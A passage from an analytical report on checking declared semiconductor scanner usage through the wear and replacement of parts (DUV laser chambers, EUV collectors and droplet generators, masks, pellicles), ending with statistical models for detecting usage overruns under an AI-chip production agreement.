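Hosts can also run a chamber beyond its stated life. Cymer (2018) reports that within a year customers installed more than 400 of the upgrades that extend service intervals, and that most of the upgraded lasers were exceeding the target interval. If a verifier assumed that chambers last 30 Gp and they actually lasted 45 Gp, it would miss a third of the pulses. But overrunning a chamber is probably riskier than overrunning a collector, because a worn chamber's uneven pulses can spoil the chips, whereas a dim collector mainly slows the scanner.

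### Contracts that charge by the pulse

For many DUV lasers, a verifier may not need to estimate pulses from parts, because customers pay by the pulse under Cymer's OnPulse contracts. Under these contracts, Cymer also supplies replacement parts, on-site engineers and continuous monitoring. Cymer reported in its 2012 filing that the contracts covered more than 77 percent of active production light sources, and that it recorded the revenue monthly based on the number of pulses. The arrangement continued after Cymer's sale to ASML. An announcement in EE Journal (2015) states that OnPulse costs "scale directly with wafer production".

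Such invoices, like a fee for each wafer, would be better evidence than almost any part, because Cymer loses money if the count is too low, and they come monthly. They presumably depend on the laser's own pulse counter, which a verifier could read as a separate check.

The parts would still help to expose a host that tampered with the counter. If the counter recorded only half the pulses, chambers rated at 40 Gp would seem to wear out after 20 Gp. Cymer pays for the replacements under these contracts, so it would have good reason to investigate.

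Sales of spare parts are a poor substitute for the invoices. Cymer's revenue from replacement parts and refurbishment fell from $113.5 million in 2010 to $46.6 million in 2012, while its revenue from contracts and service agreements rose from $225.1 million to $325.0 million. Much of the fall was probably due to customers switching to contracts that include parts. A verifier looking only at parts sales might have concluded that fabs were running their lasers much less.

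It is unclear how many DUV lasers have pulse-based contracts today, especially in China. In its 2025 results, ASML attributed part of the growth in service and upgrade sales to "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers", so at least some of its service income still rises with use. ASML does not specify which machines are involved.

Worn chambers are also evidence of how much a machine has run. In 2012, Cymer charged less for certain new modules if the customer returned the old one, and it refurbished chambers in South Korea for much of the Asia-Pacific region. An inspector there could measure how far the electrodes had eroded and compare that with the number of pulses billed. Nobody appears to have published a calibration relating erosion to pulse count, but Cymer has probably examined enough old chambers to make one.

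### Laser gas

The gas in an excimer laser is mostly neon, with a little argon or krypton and a trace of fluorine. The fluorine reacts with the metal inside the chamber, and impurities build up until the laser needs fresh gas. Most of this results from use, but some fluorine also reacts while the laser is idle, so the need for fresh gas also depends on elapsed time.

Changes in gas management have made refills a poor measure of running time. Silicon Semiconductor reports that a Cymer system extended the refill interval from 100 million pulses to 2 billion, or from 4.6 hours of firing to 93 at 6,000 pulses a second. A verifier who counted refills and assumed the old interval would underestimate the number of pulses by a factor of 20. Cymer designed a later version to make the gas last twice as long, and Gigaphoton's GT63A no longer needs new gas for routine wavelength calibration.

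Gas purchases are also hard to trace to a scanner. Many companies sell neon, one supply can serve several lasers, and a fab can store or recycle the gas. Mixtures containing fluorine don't keep as well, which limits how much a host can stockpile. A separate part, the fluorine trap, removes fluorine from the exhaust. Gigaphoton's 2006 list gives its replacement interval as 200 cycles. If a cycle is one gas change, used traps would show roughly how often the laser changed its gas, but not how many pulses it fired.

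### Parts that touch the water and the wafer

The most advanced DUV scanners print through a thin layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the optics handle a wider cone of light. The water exposes several parts to a kind of wear that dry scanners do not have. Scanner makers do not appear to have published lifetimes for these parts, so the description below is based on how the parts work.

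The immersion hood surrounds the bottom of the lens, supplying water and sucking it away. Its surfaces wear with use, but contamination and accidents probably cause many replacements. Flakes of the wafer's light-sensitive film can lodge in the hood's openings, and a collision with the moving stage can ruin it at once. Filters and seals in the water system are mostly replaced on a calendar schedule.

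The wafer table is more promising as evidence. Each wafer rests on thousands of tiny pins and wears them slightly by rubbing against them as the table grips and releases it. This wear depends on the number of wafers loaded, which tracks chip output more closely than the number of pulses does. EUV scanners hold wafers on similar pins, so measuring pin wear might work for both types of machine. But a single hard particle can damage the table early, and wear also depends on how rough the backs of the wafers are.

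### The laser that drives an EUV source

An EUV source needs a much more powerful laser than a DUV scanner does. A carbon dioxide laser from TRUMPF starts with a pulse of a few watts and amplifies it in stages by a factor of more than 10,000, to about 40 kilowatts. Its amplifiers contain gas, power supplies, pumps or blowers, and optics that transmit or reflect the beam.

Only some of these parts are likely to wear with firing hours. TRUMPF based the system on a laser that runs continuously, which suggests that its amplifiers stay powered between exposures. If they do, their power supplies and blowers age whenever the laser is on, even when it is not firing at tin. Wear on the mirrors and windows in the beam path should track the number of pulses more closely, although dust on a surface can make it overheat and fail suddenly.

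There may also be few failures to count. In Schilling's interview, TRUMPF's Martin Sauter says the laser is available more than 99 percent of the time, which leaves less than 88 hours of downtime a year. Most service on it is preventive, so replacement dates may reflect the maintenance plan more than wear. Sauter also mentions work to reduce losses in the laser's performance, including in machines already at customers' fabs. If output declines steadily with use, ASML's records of laser power might be better evidence of use than the replacements.

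Deliveries of these parts may be hard for outsiders to see. TRUMPF has spare parts centers in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so most EUV fabs can get a part from a center in the same country, without it passing through customs at the time of the repair.

A new laser will make old replacement rates less useful. TRUMPF (2025) describes a fundamentally redesigned model that is intended to be more reliable than its predecessor, with the first deliveries to ASML planned for 2026. In a workshop abstract in EUV Litho's collection, Jens Brunne promises "major improvements in serviceability" from a new carbon dioxide platform, probably the same one. The abstract does not give module lifetimes or identify which service tasks will become simpler.

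Other abstracts in the collection describe lasers that TRUMPF is developing for the longer term. These have a wavelength of about 2 micrometers and amplify light in glass fibers or other solid materials instead of gas. If ASML adopted them, a verifier would need a completely new list of parts and lifetimes.

### The source vessel and the scanner's optics

Tin builds up on the walls of the source vessel as the source fires, so the vessel's condition depends partly on use. But heise online notes that the vessel is modular and that technicians can clean it. A fab can choose to clean it early or late. A replacement vessel would be easy to trace because it is large and specific to EUV.

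The mirrors beyond the source are much better protected from tin than the collector is, but EUV light can still grow a carbon film on them or oxidize their surfaces. Hydrogen removes some of the carbon. Fabs should rarely need to replace these mirrors, and a replacement would require a long realignment. A host will therefore usually have replaced none of them, whether or not it has exceeded its declared hours.

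The lens of a DUV scanner also stays in place for years, but it may retain a record of use. Ultraviolet pulses gradually compact fused silica, the glass in many lens elements. Laboratory studies have found a relationship of roughly this form:

$$\text{compaction} \propto \left(\frac{N I^2}{\tau}\right)^{0.6}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pulses, $I$ is the energy per unit area in each pulse and $\tau$ is the pulse length. Longer pulses cause less compaction and so extend the life of the lens, a benefit that Cymer's filing mentions. Doubling the number of pulses would increase compaction by about 50 percent. A verifier would need the maker's original measurements of the lens and a history of how the host had used it, because different masks and settings send light through different parts of the glass. Lens compaction is therefore a possible subject for research, but it is not ready to use as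 a check.

### Which parts make the best evidence?

The table ranks these parts, along with collectors, tin and droplet generators, by their likely value to a verifier. The ranking is based on how closely each part's wear follows use, how few suppliers it has, how easily a verifier can trace it, and how long a host could keep the machine running without replacing it once it is due. The ratings are judgments, since manufacturers have published lifetimes for only a few of the parts.

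| Rank | Part | Link to use | Suppliers | Ease of tracing | Time without a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DUV discharge chamber | Close; pulses | Few | High | Weeks or months |
| 2 | EUV collector, measured after removal | Fairly close; pulses | ASML | High | Months, with less light |
| 3 | EUV droplet generator | Close; stream hours | ASML | High | None |
| 4 | DUV line-narrowing module and laser mirrors | Close; pulses | Few | High | Weeks or months |
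| 5 | EUV drive laser modules | Mixed; pulses and time switched on | TRUMPF | Medium | Often none |
| 6 | Wafer table | Mixed; wafers and accidents | Few | Medium | Months |
| 7 | EUV source vessel | Loose; depends on cleaning | ASML | High | Months, with cleaning |
| 8 | Immersion hood | Loose; often accidents | Few | Medium | Weeks, with cleaning |
| 9 | Scanner lens or mirrors | Too slow to count replacements | Very few | High | Years |
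| 10 | Tin | Close; stream hours | Many | Low | None, but easy to store |
| 11 | Laser gas | Loose; depends on the gas system | Many | Low | Days or weeks, but easy to store |

This ranking gives the most weight to how closely a part's replacement tracks machine use. Only one company makes the EUV source vessel, and a new one would be hard to hide, but the vessel ranks below the wafer table because cleaning can postpone its replacement. Tin and laser gas rank last because a host can buy them from many suppliers and stockpile them.

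Discharge chambers rank first because they have published lifetimes in pulses and wear out often enough for inspectors to count replacements. The collector ranks second only if inspectors can measure it. If they can only count replacements, the droplet generator is more useful than the collector because the source cannot run without one.

The main weakness of discharge chambers as evidence is that a host might buy them from another supplier. In 2012, Cymer and Gigaphoton were the only two companies selling DUV lasers to ASML, Nikon and Canon, so their combined records could have covered nearly every DUV scanner that used an excimer laser. Chinese companies have since been developing their own excimer lasers. If one of them learned to make chambers that fit Cymer's or Gigaphoton's lasers, a Chinese fab could replace worn chambers without either company knowing.

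## Do masks and pellicles wear enough to reveal extra exposures?

A scanner sends light onto the mask about a hundred times for each wafer, once for every rectangle it prints. Masks and the pellicles over them therefore age with use. An EUV pellicle may last only days, so a fab that uses pellicles on many layers goes through far more of them than collectors or droplet generators. But masks and pellicles are not parts of the scanner, which limits how much they can reveal about any one machine.

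A DUV mask is a plate of very pure glass. Light passes through it except where a patterned film blocks or weakens the beam. The mask's pellicle, a thin polymer film on a frame, keeps particles a few millimeters from the pattern, where they are too far out of focus to print.

Like the collector, an EUV mask is a layered mirror. *Boosting blister formation on EUV masks by hydrogen and water vapor*, by Hayase, Ishida and colleagues, describes tests on masks with 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers under a thin cap of ruthenium. A tantalum-based material on top forms the pattern by absorbing light. The light arrives at an angle of about 6 degrees, according to WikiChip Fuse, and reflects only from the bare areas.

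### Carbon, oxygen and hydrogen on EUV masks

EUV light breaks up stray hydrocarbons and leaves carbon on the mask and the scanner's mirrors. Hydrogen gas at about 5 pascals removes some of this carbon. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021), by researchers at ASML, explains that the light turns the hydrogen into a plasma that is "highly aggressive" toward mirrors and the materials around them.

Carbon and oxide on a mask are poor measures of use. Both build up while the mask sits in cleanroom air, and exposing the first few wafers removes much of the buildup, so a mask with a lot of carbon may have spent months on a shelf.

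Hydrogen damage is more promising because it builds up with dose. Hydrogen gets under the ruthenium cap and can lift it into blisters, which spoil the pattern. Hayase and colleagues measured the dose at which this happens, using a beam intense enough to deliver weeks of normal exposure in about an hour. At 5 pascals of hydrogen, one piece of a patterned mask blistered after 179 kJ/cm², and another blistered after 109 kJ/cm² with a trace of water vapor added.

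These doses can be turned into a rough number of wafers. Suppose the wafer needs 30 mJ/cm² and each mirror reflects 65 percent of the light. The light reflects seven times, from the mask and then from six projection mirrors, and the image shrinks to one-sixteenth of its area. The bare parts of the mask then receive

$$\frac{30}{0.65^7 \times 16} \approx 38 \text{ mJ/cm}^2$$

per exposure, or 3.8 J/cm² for a wafer with 100 exposures. At that rate, the mask would blister after about 47,000 wafers in dry hydrogen and 28,000 with water vapor. An early report of bulges on an EUV mask after about 40,000 wafers falls between the two.

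However, the blistering threshold depends heavily on how the mask was made. Hayase and colleagues also tested unpatterned masks, known as blanks. A standard blank had no blisters after 986 kJ/cm², equivalent to exposing more than 250,000 wafers, even with water vapor and 14 times the hydrogen pressure of a scanner. A blank with deliberately weakened layers blistered at 207 kJ/cm² under the same conditions. A verifier could therefore infer very little from the absence of blisters.

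Exposure also changes a mask before any blister forms. In the same study, exposed areas of a mask contained more hydrogen than unexposed ones, so comparing the two might indicate the total dose. Reflectivity looks less useful, because it rose by about 4 percent on a blank exposed in hydrogen alone but by only 0.5 percent on one exposed in hydrogen and water vapor. Nobody appears to have calibrated either effect against the number of wafers printed.

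### How often fabs clean EUV masks

In practice, particles may limit a mask's life more than hydrogen does. A particle on the pattern prints the same defect on every wafer until someone notices and cleans the mask. Chen's *Mask Contamination* reports up to one new particle a day at SK Hynix in 2015, an ASML target of one per 10,000 wafers, and a recent Micron assumption of one per 20,000.

Each cleaning wears the mask a little. Oxygen can get through the ruthenium cap and oxidize the silicon below, which makes the layers peel. Acid can change the width of the pattern's lines. Micron found that some delicate patterns had a much smaller usable focus range after ten cleanings. Chen multiplies ten cleanings by 20,000 wafers per cleaning to get a mask life of about 200,000 wafers. A busy fab would replace such a mask about twice a year, while a DUV mask lasts about five times as long.

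Ten cleanings is only a rough limit. *Effect of SPM-based cleaning POR on EUV mask performance* reports that 30 cycles of Samsung's acid cleaning significantly changed only the pattern's line widths, and that an acid-free method removed much less material. Finer patterns on newer masks probably tolerate less change. The time between cleanings also varies. *TSMC develops dry-clean technique for EUV mask* (Chen and Shen, 2020) reports that TSMC cut the particles landing on its masks from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to fewer than ten. A verifier who assumed the old particle rate would expect far too many cleanings.

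Mask counts are also too small to reveal much about extra exposures. If a mask lasts for 200,000 wafers, a layer printed on 200,000 wafers a year uses one mask a year, and a layer printed on 400,000 uses two. The second mask could just as well be a spare or carry a corrected design.

### Haze on DUV masks

The relevant kind of mask wear for Chinese fabs is haze. It usually consists of ammonium sulfate crystals, which form from cleaning residue and from ammonia, sulfur dioxide and moisture in the air. DUV light makes them grow. According to Semiconductor Digest, haze forms only when these ingredients move together and crystallize. A mask can therefore look clean for thousands of wafers and then deteriorate quickly.

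The dose at which haze appears depends on the mask's surroundings as well as on its use. Semiconductor Digest describes a case in which haze had spread over the glass side of a mask after less than 1 kJ of total exposure. The usual inspections of the patterned side could not detect it. Another type, organic haze, probably comes from the pellicle and its glue. It often appears within ten wafers and disappears after about 10,000, so a mask without organic haze may have been used more than a mask with it.

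Fabs manage haze by limiting how many wafers a mask prints before its next cleaning. Entegris' *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*, a supplier's case study at the Taiwanese chipmaker Inotera, describes a target of up to 20,000 wafers between cleanings. If a host declares 200,000 wafers a year for one layer, the mask would need ten cleanings a year at that limit, or 20 if the true volume were twice as high. Each cleaning of the patterned side normally also requires a new pellicle, because workers have to remove the old one.

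But better masks can hide an overrun. Kuroki, Matsui and Kojima (2024) report in *Evaluation and countermeasures verification of haze on ArF PSM* that a new film with a protective layer had more than four times the haze resistance of the usual one. If this extended the interval between cleanings to 80,000 wafers, a host that printed 400,000 would need only five cleanings, half as many as the verifier expected for 200,000. *Characterization and reduction of pellicle degradation due to haze formation* describes a flash-memory fab where more space between the pellicle's frame and the pattern greatly raised the dose allowed between cleanings.

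The records that fabs use to schedule mask cleaning would be better evidence than the haze itself. In 2006, Samsung Electronics applied for a patent on forecasting haze from each mask's accumulated dose and time in production. A fab with such a system already records how much each mask has printed, but the host keeps those records, as it does the scanner's log.

### Why EUV pellicles wear out so fast

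An EUV pellicle has to be extremely thin because the light crosses it twice, on the way to the mask and back, and the film absorbs some each time. ASML's most advanced pellicle in 2022 was 13 nanometers thick, according to *Indistinguishable from magic* (Brunton, 2022). In a near-vacuum, a film this thin loses heat mostly by radiation, so it becomes very hot. AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes* gives 600 °C for a 400 W source, more than the polysilicon in ASML's first pellicles could withstand.

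Hydrogen plasma also attacks the hot film. Newer pellicles are made of metal silicide or carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes let more light through, but their carbon reacts with hydrogen to form gases such as methane, which gradually erodes the film. A protective coating slows the erosion but absorbs and scatters light.

Pellicle transmission has improved a lot since 2019, when ASML's pellicles let through 83 percent of the light per pass, or 69 percent over two passes. By 2021 ASML was selling pellicles that let through 88 percent per pass. Mitsui Chemicals, a Japanese supplier, promises at least 92 percent per pass for its nanotube pellicles, or about 85 percent over two.

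Pellicle lifetimes are still short. Chen cites tests by the Korean company S&S Tech in which a silicide film ruptured after five hours of exposure at 400 W and a coated nanotube film lasted 13 hours. If the light was on for all of those hours, and a scanner exposes 185 wafers an hour with its light on 60 percent of the time, the films would last about 1,500 and 4,000 wafers.

Other figures for nanotube pellicles are similar. *CNT Pellicles Explained*, a blog post by silentvalue, an investor in a nanotube company, cites an ASML-related paper from late 2025 that gives about 5,000 wafers. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) write in *Multilayered EUV pellicle* that it is challenging for a pellicle to stay stable for more than 5,000 wafers at over 90 percent transmission. In *High-transparency pellicles for high-power EUV lithography*, Lima, Ueda and colleagues (2022) wanted pellicles to last 10,000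 wafers or more, and tested films under conditions similar to those of a 600 W source.

For silicide pellicles in production, Chen (2025), in *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles*, repeats a report that TSMC would have to replace its pellicles every three to four days, or every 4,500 to 6,000 wafers at 1,500 wafers a day. No figure for how many wafers silicide pellicles last at the 500 to 600 W of the newest sources appears to be public. They may well last for fewer, and the problem will grow as source power rises. ASML's van de Kerkhof (2024), in *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle*, expects source powers of 800 to 1,000 W to challenge pellicles "to the extreme".

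### From pellicles to wafers

If a pellicle lasts for a known number of wafers, the calculation for one product layer is simple:

$$\text{pellicles per year} = \frac{\text{wafers per year}}{\text{wafers per pellicle}}$$

Suppose a host declares 200,000 wafers a year of a chip but prints 400,000, and always uses a pellicle on the layer in question.

| Wafers per pellicle | Pellicles at the declared volume | Pellicles at twice that volume |
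|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a host declares 200,000 wafers but exposes 400,000. If each pellicle lasts for 5,000 wafers, the verifier should expect 40 pellicles and would find 80, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the verifier assumes a life of 5,000 wafers and the pellicles really last for 10,000, the host uses exactly the expected 40 and the count doesn't reveal the overrun.

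An error of that size is realistic. silentvalue mentions lifetimes of up to 20,000 exposures in accelerated tests, four times the figure from the ASML-related paper. Lifetimes also change quickly. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC had made its pellicles last four times as long, with 4.5 times as many wafers printed per pellicle.

Worn pellicles could help correct the estimate. Many should come out of the scanner intact, because a fab has good reason to replace a pellicle before it ruptures and fragments land on the mask or inside the scanner. The transmission of the silicide film that S&S Tech tested fell from 92 to 90 percent in the four hours before the film failed. An inspector who could measure transmission to a tenth of a percentage point might be able to tell a lightly used film from a nearly worn-out one. The transmission of a nanotube film could instead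 rise with use, because a film that loses carbon may let more light through.

The larger problem is that a fab can leave the pellicle off. According to Chen, EUV users generally do, partly because pellicles break and cost over $10,000 each. A host could therefore use pellicles only for its declared wafers and accept more defects on the rest, and its pellicle count would match its declaration.

A fab that prints without pellicles creates additional records because it has to check its wafers for repeating defects. Chen suggests that a check might be necessary about every 100 wafers, or 2,000 checks for 200,000 wafers and 4,000 for 400,000. SemiWiki's *Defect management for EUV without pellicles* describes how, when a check finds a dirty mask, the fab cleans it and exposes more test wafers before resuming production. But the host decides how often to check and keeps the results. The test exposures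 also wear the mask without producing any chips.

### A mask can move between scanners

Even a perfect count of a mask's exposures would not show how long any particular scanner ran, because operators load a mask into whichever suitable machine is free. If a mask has printed 200,000 wafers, they may all have gone through one scanner or been split among ten. A scanner that prints 20 layers also uses at least 20 masks, so each mask's count covers only part of that scanner's use. A verifier would have to add up the exposures of every mask in the fab and compare the total with the declared hours of all its scanners.

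For an agreement that limits AI chips, though, masks have an advantage over every scanner part because each mask is made for one layer of one chip design, whereas a collector wears the same whether the scanner prints AI chips or phone chips. A verifier who knew which masks were for an AI chip could estimate how many wafers of that chip the fab had printed.

The masks for one chip also provide a check on one another. Each finished wafer normally needs one pass with every mask, so the masks should all have printed a similar number of wafers, apart from test wafers and repeated work. If most masks have printed 400,000 wafers but one appears to have printed 200,000, the host probably has another copy of that mask.

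A host could get around this by making a complete second set of masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Pellicles Finally Ready* gives an average price of about $300,000 for an EUV mask and $100,000 for a leading-edge DUV mask. A set of 25 EUV and 50 DUV masks would therefore cost about $12.5 million, which is very little compared with the value of 200,000 undeclared wafers of AI chips.

### What mask shops and pellicle suppliers know

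An independent mask shop would have a record of that second set. Its order files should include who ordered each mask, when it shipped, and whether it repeated an existing pattern. Repeat orders are the most interesting to a verifier, because a fab that orders another copy of the same mask either has worn one out or wants to print on more machines at once. Orders for new patterns mostly reflect design work. If the shop also cleans masks and replaces pellicles, its files would show how often each mask came back.

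The largest chipmakers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, mostly make their most advanced masks themselves rather than use independent shops, as does SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. They still buy blanks, and EUV blanks come mainly from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. A host can't have made more new masks than the number of blanks it started with plus those delivered since, although the count of new masks includes those made for research and those that failed inspection.

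There are also few pellicle suppliers. ASML was once the only maker of EUV pellicles, but it transferred production to Mitsui Chemicals, and Optics & Photonics News mentions other suppliers. Mitsui planned to finish a plant in December 2025 that could make 5,000 nanotube pellicles a year. Silentvalue estimates that Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, would need about 2,000 pellicles a year for 600,000 wafers with 25 EUV layers each, assuming every layer used a pellicle and each pellicle lasted 7,500 exposures. The new plant could supply only two or three fabs of that size, so it would be hard for a customer to double its orders without the supplier noticing.

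TSMC, the most important host for AI chips, may soon need no outside pellicle supplier. Chen and Li report in *TSMC turns legacy fabs into EUV pellicle powerhouse* that the company is converting old fabs to make its own pellicles, and SemiWiki identifies one of them as Fab 3 in Hsinchu. A pellicle made there and used in Taiwan would produce no customs entry or outside invoice. The verifier could inspect the pellicle plant but would be relying on TSMC's own production figures.

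### Protecting chip designs during an inspection

Masks are among the most sensitive objects in a fab, because each one carries a full layer of the chip at four times its printed size. Someone with images of the whole set could reconstruct much of the circuit. Fabs adjust the shapes on a mask to correct for distortions in printing, so the images would reveal manufacturing methods as well. The designs usually belong to the fab's customers, who would have to trust the inspectors too.

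EUV images of a mask, like ordinary photographs, may be a danger. In an abstract from the EUV Litho workshop, Laura Waller of the University of California, Berkeley, describes software that combines several EUV images of a mask to recover details that a single image does not show, including three-dimensional effects at the edges of the pattern. An instrument installed to measure wear could also collect such images, so the host would want to control both the instrument and its data.

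Inspectors could avoid seeing most of the pattern by measuring only the scribe lines, the narrow strips between chips where a saw later cuts the wafer. These strips receive light in the same exposures as the chips but mostly carry alignment marks and test structures. An inspector could measure their reflectivity through a cover that hides everything else. To check for extra copies of a mask, the mask shop could compare digital fingerprints of its pattern files and report only which ones match, without revealing the designs.

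Used pellicles are much safer to hand over than masks. A pellicle has no pattern, and it sits so far from the mask that it should carry at most a blurred trace of the mask's pattern. A host that refused to let inspectors examine its masks might still agree to return every used pellicle for measurement.

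## How large an overrun could this evidence detect?

Even an honest fab will sometimes use more collectors, discharge chambers or pellicles than average, so a verifier has to decide how many are too many. The starting point is the number of replacements to expect if the declared hours are true:

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{\text{declared firing hours} \times 3600\,f}{L \times 10^9}$$

Here $f$ is the number of pulses per second and $L$ is the part's average life in gigapulses. The verifier counts the actual replacements and raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The false-alarm rate is the chance that an honest host's count reaches the threshold. The chance of detection is the same probability for a host with an overrun of a given size.

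Nuclear inspectors use the same two measures to plan their work. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* recommends a very small false-alarm rate, such as 1 percent, because every alarm needs investigating. It lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common low, medium and high targets for the probability of detection.

### One scanner for one year

Suppose an EUV source fires at 50 kHz and uses up a collector mirror every 200 Gp on average. The host declares 2,000 firing hours a year but runs 5,000. The verifier expects 1.8 mirror swaps a year, but the true average is 4.5.

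This is close to the largest overrun possible from that declaration. Chen reports that the availability of EUV machines ranged from 75 to 95 percent in mid-2021. If a scanner is available 95 percent of the time and its source fires for 60 percent of that time, the source fires for 4,993 hours a year. A smaller overrun would be harder to detect.

The simplest assumption is that mirrors fail at random, so that a new mirror is as likely to need replacing in the next hour of firing as an old one. The number of swaps then follows a Poisson distribution:

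$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number of swaps. For the illustration, this gives:

| Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more swaps | 11% | 66% |
| 5 or more swaps | 4% | 47% |
| 6 or more swaps | 1% | 30% |

None of these thresholds works well. With the alarm set at five, the verifier would miss a host that runs its scanner for two and a half times the declared hours more than half the time. If the hosts of all 314 EUV scanners on ASML's list honestly declared 2,000 hours, the same alarm would falsely flag about 11 scanners a year.

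The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common overruns are. If one scanner in twenty has an overrun of this size and the rest have none, only about 40 percent of the scanners that reach five swaps would be overrunning. A verifier could reasonably respond to such an alarm by asking for the old mirrors, but not by accusing the host.

### Ten scanners together

Pooling the counts from several scanners makes an overrun much easier to detect. If a host has ten such scanners and overruns on all of them, the verifier expects 18 swaps in a year, but the true average is 45. An alarm set at 30 swaps would go off falsely about 0.6 percent of the time and catch the overrun more than 99 percent of the time.

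The DUV evidence would work on a similar scale. In the earlier example of 20 scanners with 40 Gp discharge chambers, the verifier expected about 11 services a year and the true average was about 24. If services also came at random, an alarm set at 18 services a year would go off falsely about 3 percent of the time and detect the overrun about 90 percent of the time.

If a host overran on only one of its ten EUV scanners, the expected total would rise from 18 to just 20.7, and the pooled test would nearly always miss the overrun. The host would also gain less, since the other nine scanners would be running as declared. Missing such an overrun matters less under an agreement that limits a fab's total output than under one that limits each machine.

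### Parts that wear out at a regular age

Real mirrors probably do not fail at random. If tin builds up steadily, a mirror should rarely need replacing in its first week, and its replacement becomes more likely as it darkens. The usual description of such wear is a renewal model, in which each part's life is an independent draw from the same distribution and the clock restarts at every replacement. Over a long period,

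$$\text{variance of the count} \approx c^2 \times \text{expected count}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the part's life divided by its mean. Random failures have $c = 1$. If lives typically vary by 30 percent around their mean, $c = 0.3$ and the variance is only 9 percent as large.

Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to count nerve impulses. In the simulations in *Fluctuation scaling in neural spike trains* (2014), an average of about five events per counting period was enough for the long-run relationship to hold. One scanner in the illustration is expected to have fewer than two swaps a year. *Fano Factor*, a paper on the ratio of variance to mean, explains that in very short periods the counts behave as if they were random. With mirrors, this is because a verifier who does not know how worn a mirror was on January 1 cannot tell whether its replacement is due in January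 or June.

Even so, regular wear would improve the test a lot. If module lives had a 30 percent spread and followed a gamma distribution, a common choice for wear, an alarm set at four swaps on one scanner would go off falsely well under 1 percent of the time and catch the overrun more than 90 percent of the time. Under random failure, the same threshold gave a false alarm rate of 11 percent and a detection rate of 66 percent.

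It is unclear which model fits better. WikiChip Fuse described collector lifetimes as fairly predictable in 2019, but the large tin particles that Panici and Ruzic blame for most of the lost reflectivity may arrive irregularly. Nobody appears to have published data on how much collector lifetimes vary. Both models also assume that the host replaces mirrors at the same level of wear whatever it has declared, so a host can defeat the count under either model by keeping mirrors in use longer.

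### The limit for small overruns

Let $r$ be actual use divided by declared use. The number of replacements the verifier must expect under the declaration, before the test is good enough, is roughly

$$\lambda_0 \approx c^2\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.28\sqrt{r}}{r-1}\right)^2$$

for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection chance of 90 percent. With random failures and the mirrors in the illustration, that means:

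| Overrun | Expected replacements needed | Scanner-years of records |
|---|---|---|
| 150% | 6 | 3 |
| 100% | 12 | 7 |
| 50% | 41 | 23 |
| 20% | 230 | 130 |

Detecting an overrun half as large takes roughly four times as many replacements, or a little less for large overruns. A host with ten scanners would have to supply 13 years of records before a 20 percent overrun showed up reliably.

If part lifetimes vary by only 30 percent, detecting the 20 percent overrun takes about 21 expected replacements instead of 230. One scanner would still take 12 years to need that many. Watching many scanners for one year is less efficient, requiring about 23 scanners and 41 expected replacements, because the verifier doesn't know how worn the mirrors are at the start. Measuring every mirror at the start and end of the year would make up most of the lost efficiency.

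These figures assume that the verifier knows the average life exactly, which I would not count on for any EUV part.

 

Suppose the maker's data show only that a mirror lasts between 160 and 240 Gp. To avoid accusing an honest host, the verifier has to allow for the shorter life and accept 2.25 swaps a year. If mirrors last 240 Gp, the host can fire for 3,000 hours with that many swaps. Pooling data from more scanners would not reveal this 50 percent overrun, because an error in the average mirror life affects them all alike.

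Such errors are easy to make when the parts keep improving. According to WikiChip Fuse, the life of a droplet generator rose from around 100 hours in 2014 to more than 1,000 in 2019. Good calibration data from ASML would therefore help more in detecting small overruns than additional years of counting.

### Innocent reasons for using too many parts

A high count shows only that the declared hours are inconsistent with the assumed wear rate. The error may be in the wear rate, and checking each possible reason for that would require different records.

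| Innocent cause | Record that would separate it from an overrun |
|---|---|
| Bad batch of parts | Serial numbers, and the maker's data on the same batch at other fabs |
| Source upgrade | The maker's work order, with the date and the new pulse rate and power |
| Contamination accident | Fault log, and a reflectivity map of the returned mirror |
| New machine settling in | Installation date, and early replacements on other machines of the same model |
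| Early replacement of a healthy part | Wear measured on the returned part |

A bad batch of mirrors can cause a false alarm even in the pooled test. If all ten scanners received mirrors that lasted 100 Gp instead of 200, honest use would consume 36 mirrors a year, well above the alarm threshold of 30. But other customers with mirrors from that batch should have had the same trouble, so if theirs lasted normally, a bad batch becomes a much less convincing explanation.

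A source upgrade can look like a modest overrun. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives a rate of 60,000 droplets a second for its latest commercial sources. At that rate, 2,000 firing hours would use up 2.16 mirrors on average, compared with 1.8 at 50,000 droplets a second. A verifier who still assumed the lower rate would mistake the upgrade for a 20 percent overrun.

Settling in is the vaguest of these explanations. New machines may use more parts while engineers find faulty components and adjust the source, but there are no published figures for how many more or for how long. It would be best to compare each machine with others of the same model at the same age. Without that comparison, a host that opened a new fab every year could keep attributing its extra parts use to settling in.

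### Combining several kinds of parts

An innocent explanation for extra replacements of one part often doesn't explain extra replacements of another. For instance, a bad batch of mirrors would not explain why a machine used up more droplet generators. A verifier can therefore learn more from records of two kinds of parts than from a longer list of one kind.

Suppose the scanner in the illustration also uses one droplet generator every 700 hours, the average Fomenkov gave in 2019, and that tin flows only while the scanner runs. If the source fires for 60 percent of the running time, the scanner would need 4.8 generators a year for its declared use and 11.9 for its actual use.

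| | Declared use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Collector mirrors | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Droplet generators | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| Total | 6.6 | 16.4 |

If both kinds of failure are random and independent, an alarm at a combined count of 12 has the same 4 percent false-alarm rate as an alarm at five mirrors, but raises the chance of detection from 47 to 89 percent. Adding the two counts works well here because the overrun multiplies both by 2.5. If one part wore out much more regularly than the other, the verifier would do better to give that part's count more weight.

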